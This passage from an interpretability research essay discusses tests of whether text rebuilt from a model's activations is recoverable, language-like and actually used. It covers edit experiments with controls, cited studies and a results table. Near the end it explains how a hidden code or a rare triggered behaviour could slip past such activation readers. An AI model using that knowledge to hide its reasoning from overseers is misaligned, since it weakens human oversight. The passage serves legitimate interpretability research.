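The overall FVE is nearly useless for this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the squared distance between the two activations is 0.04, the average squared error is 0.15, and always guessing the average activation would give an error of 0.50. A reconstructor that ignored the order and aimed halfway between the two would add only about 0.01 to the error, so the FVE would fall from 0.70 to 0.68. Denamganaï conjectures that this is common, and that two texts that differ in a single claim produce nearly the same reconstruction, whichever is true.

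The closest published precedent is the set of word analogies that Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave to natural language autoencoders. The analogies tested relations between single words, but not who did what to whom.

The twin is especially important here because both models will have been trained on text about dogs and cats before the experiment. If a new reader separates the left-out pairs equally well in the twin, ordinary language training had already organised the states that way.

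### Predictions written down in advance

The sheds also allow a strict test of use. Researchers change "heron" to "otter" in the text, rebuild an activation from each version and add the difference, $\Delta$, to the model's real activation. If the otter sleeps in shed 2, they write down "2" as the expected answer before running the model. The reconstructor has never learned which animal sleeps where, so it can't have put the "2" into the vector. This avoids the problem with the rabbit-to-mouse edit, where the new text contained the expected word.

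For comparison, they add random vectors $r$ of the same length:

$$\Delta_{\text{random}} = \lVert \Delta \rVert\,\frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Controls are needed because almost any large disturbance can change a model's first answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a random vector as the control when they changed "reward" to "penalty". But a random direction may not correspond to anything the model represents, so a second control should use real edits to unrelated clauses, such as "rain" to "snow", scaled to the same length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answer becomes "2" in 40 of 100 trials after the otter edit, 6 after an unrelated edit and 3 after a random vector. That would be strong evidence that the model uses the animal. If the unrelated edits also produced "2" 40 times, the change could not be attributed to the text about the otter.

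Edits rarely succeed under such strict rules. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether copying five sparse-autoencoder features from one prompt to another changed which verb GPT-2 preferred. An edit counted as a success only if copying from the chosen prompt changed the verb and copying from a control prompt didn't. The standard features never succeeded in 512 cases. Two other sets of features had average success rates of 7% and 9%, and random features never succeeded.

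Writing predictions down first also prevents researchers from treating any change as a success. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) set out three possible outcomes before testing how GPT-2 finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The features that respond to a particular name might be necessary for the answer, contribute to it, or have no effect. Removing such a feature reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73. But with 15 removed at once, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. The features that responded most selectively to one name also tended to have less effect. Because a partial effect is likely, a prediction should give the expected size of a change as well as its direction.

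Ordinary behaviour, unlike a lookup task, usually has no known right answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) get around this by editing the prompt and running the model again. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the function `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in 1 of 30. They used thousands of such experiments to build a test in which an AI agent predicts whether a given edit will change the behaviour. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if its rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by 15 or less.

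In this study, tools that read activations did not improve the predictions. The natural language autoencoder's explanations usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but said that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. One could run the same test on a model trained for readable states. The model would pass if its text improved the agent's predictions more than the twin's text did.

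A model trained that way may not use the information that can be read from its activations. In Dingeto's trained model, the chosen words were easy to read from the activation, but changing that activation had almost no effect on the model's behaviour. The training had made the information readable without requiring the model to use it.

### What each result would support

| Result | Recoverable | Language-like | Used |
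|---|---|---|---|
| States rebuilt from text keep the loss low | Yes | No evidence | Partly: the text preserves what later layers need, perhaps in a private code |
| The text names the hidden animal | Yes, including something the model worked out | No evidence | No evidence |
| Left-out pairings stay distinct | Yes | Yes, for the relations tested | No evidence |
| Edits change behaviour as predicted | Weak evidence, since an edit can work even if the original text was wrong | Weak evidence, if nothing else changes | Yes, for the edited content |

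A result in the table supports the training method only if the trained model clearly does better than its twin. If both models pass, the states were readable without the training. If both fail the edit test but the trained model's text names the heron more often, the training has made its states easier to read without changing how the model uses them.

The hidden-animal test would also detect a code that paraphrasing misses, in which ordinary sentences carry the wrong meanings, because only the right word counts as a correct answer.

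### What the text leaves out

None of these tests can show that the text is complete, because they check only the information in the text. An internal state could pass all of them and still hold other information.

The substitution test comes closest, because anything missing from the text is also missing from the rebuilt state. But it averages the loss over ordinary text, so it can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model has a hidden behaviour that matters at one token in a million, and removing it raises the loss there by 5 nats (both numbers are invented). The average loss would rise by 0.000005 nats, far too little to detect. Researchers could look for the behaviour directly if they knew what triggered it, but then they would already know most of what they wanted to learn from the text. The model could also store the information at a layer the reader doesn't cover.

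Even a complete list of intermediate results wouldn't show what calculation led from each to the next. *State over Tokens* (2025) gives the example of a program that outputs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 on the way to 42. Another program might output only 1, 2 and 5 before reaching the same answer, and recalculate the missing numbers each time. Similarly, a text that correctly mentions the heron doesn't show how the model got from Tamsin to the heron, or what else it computed along the way.
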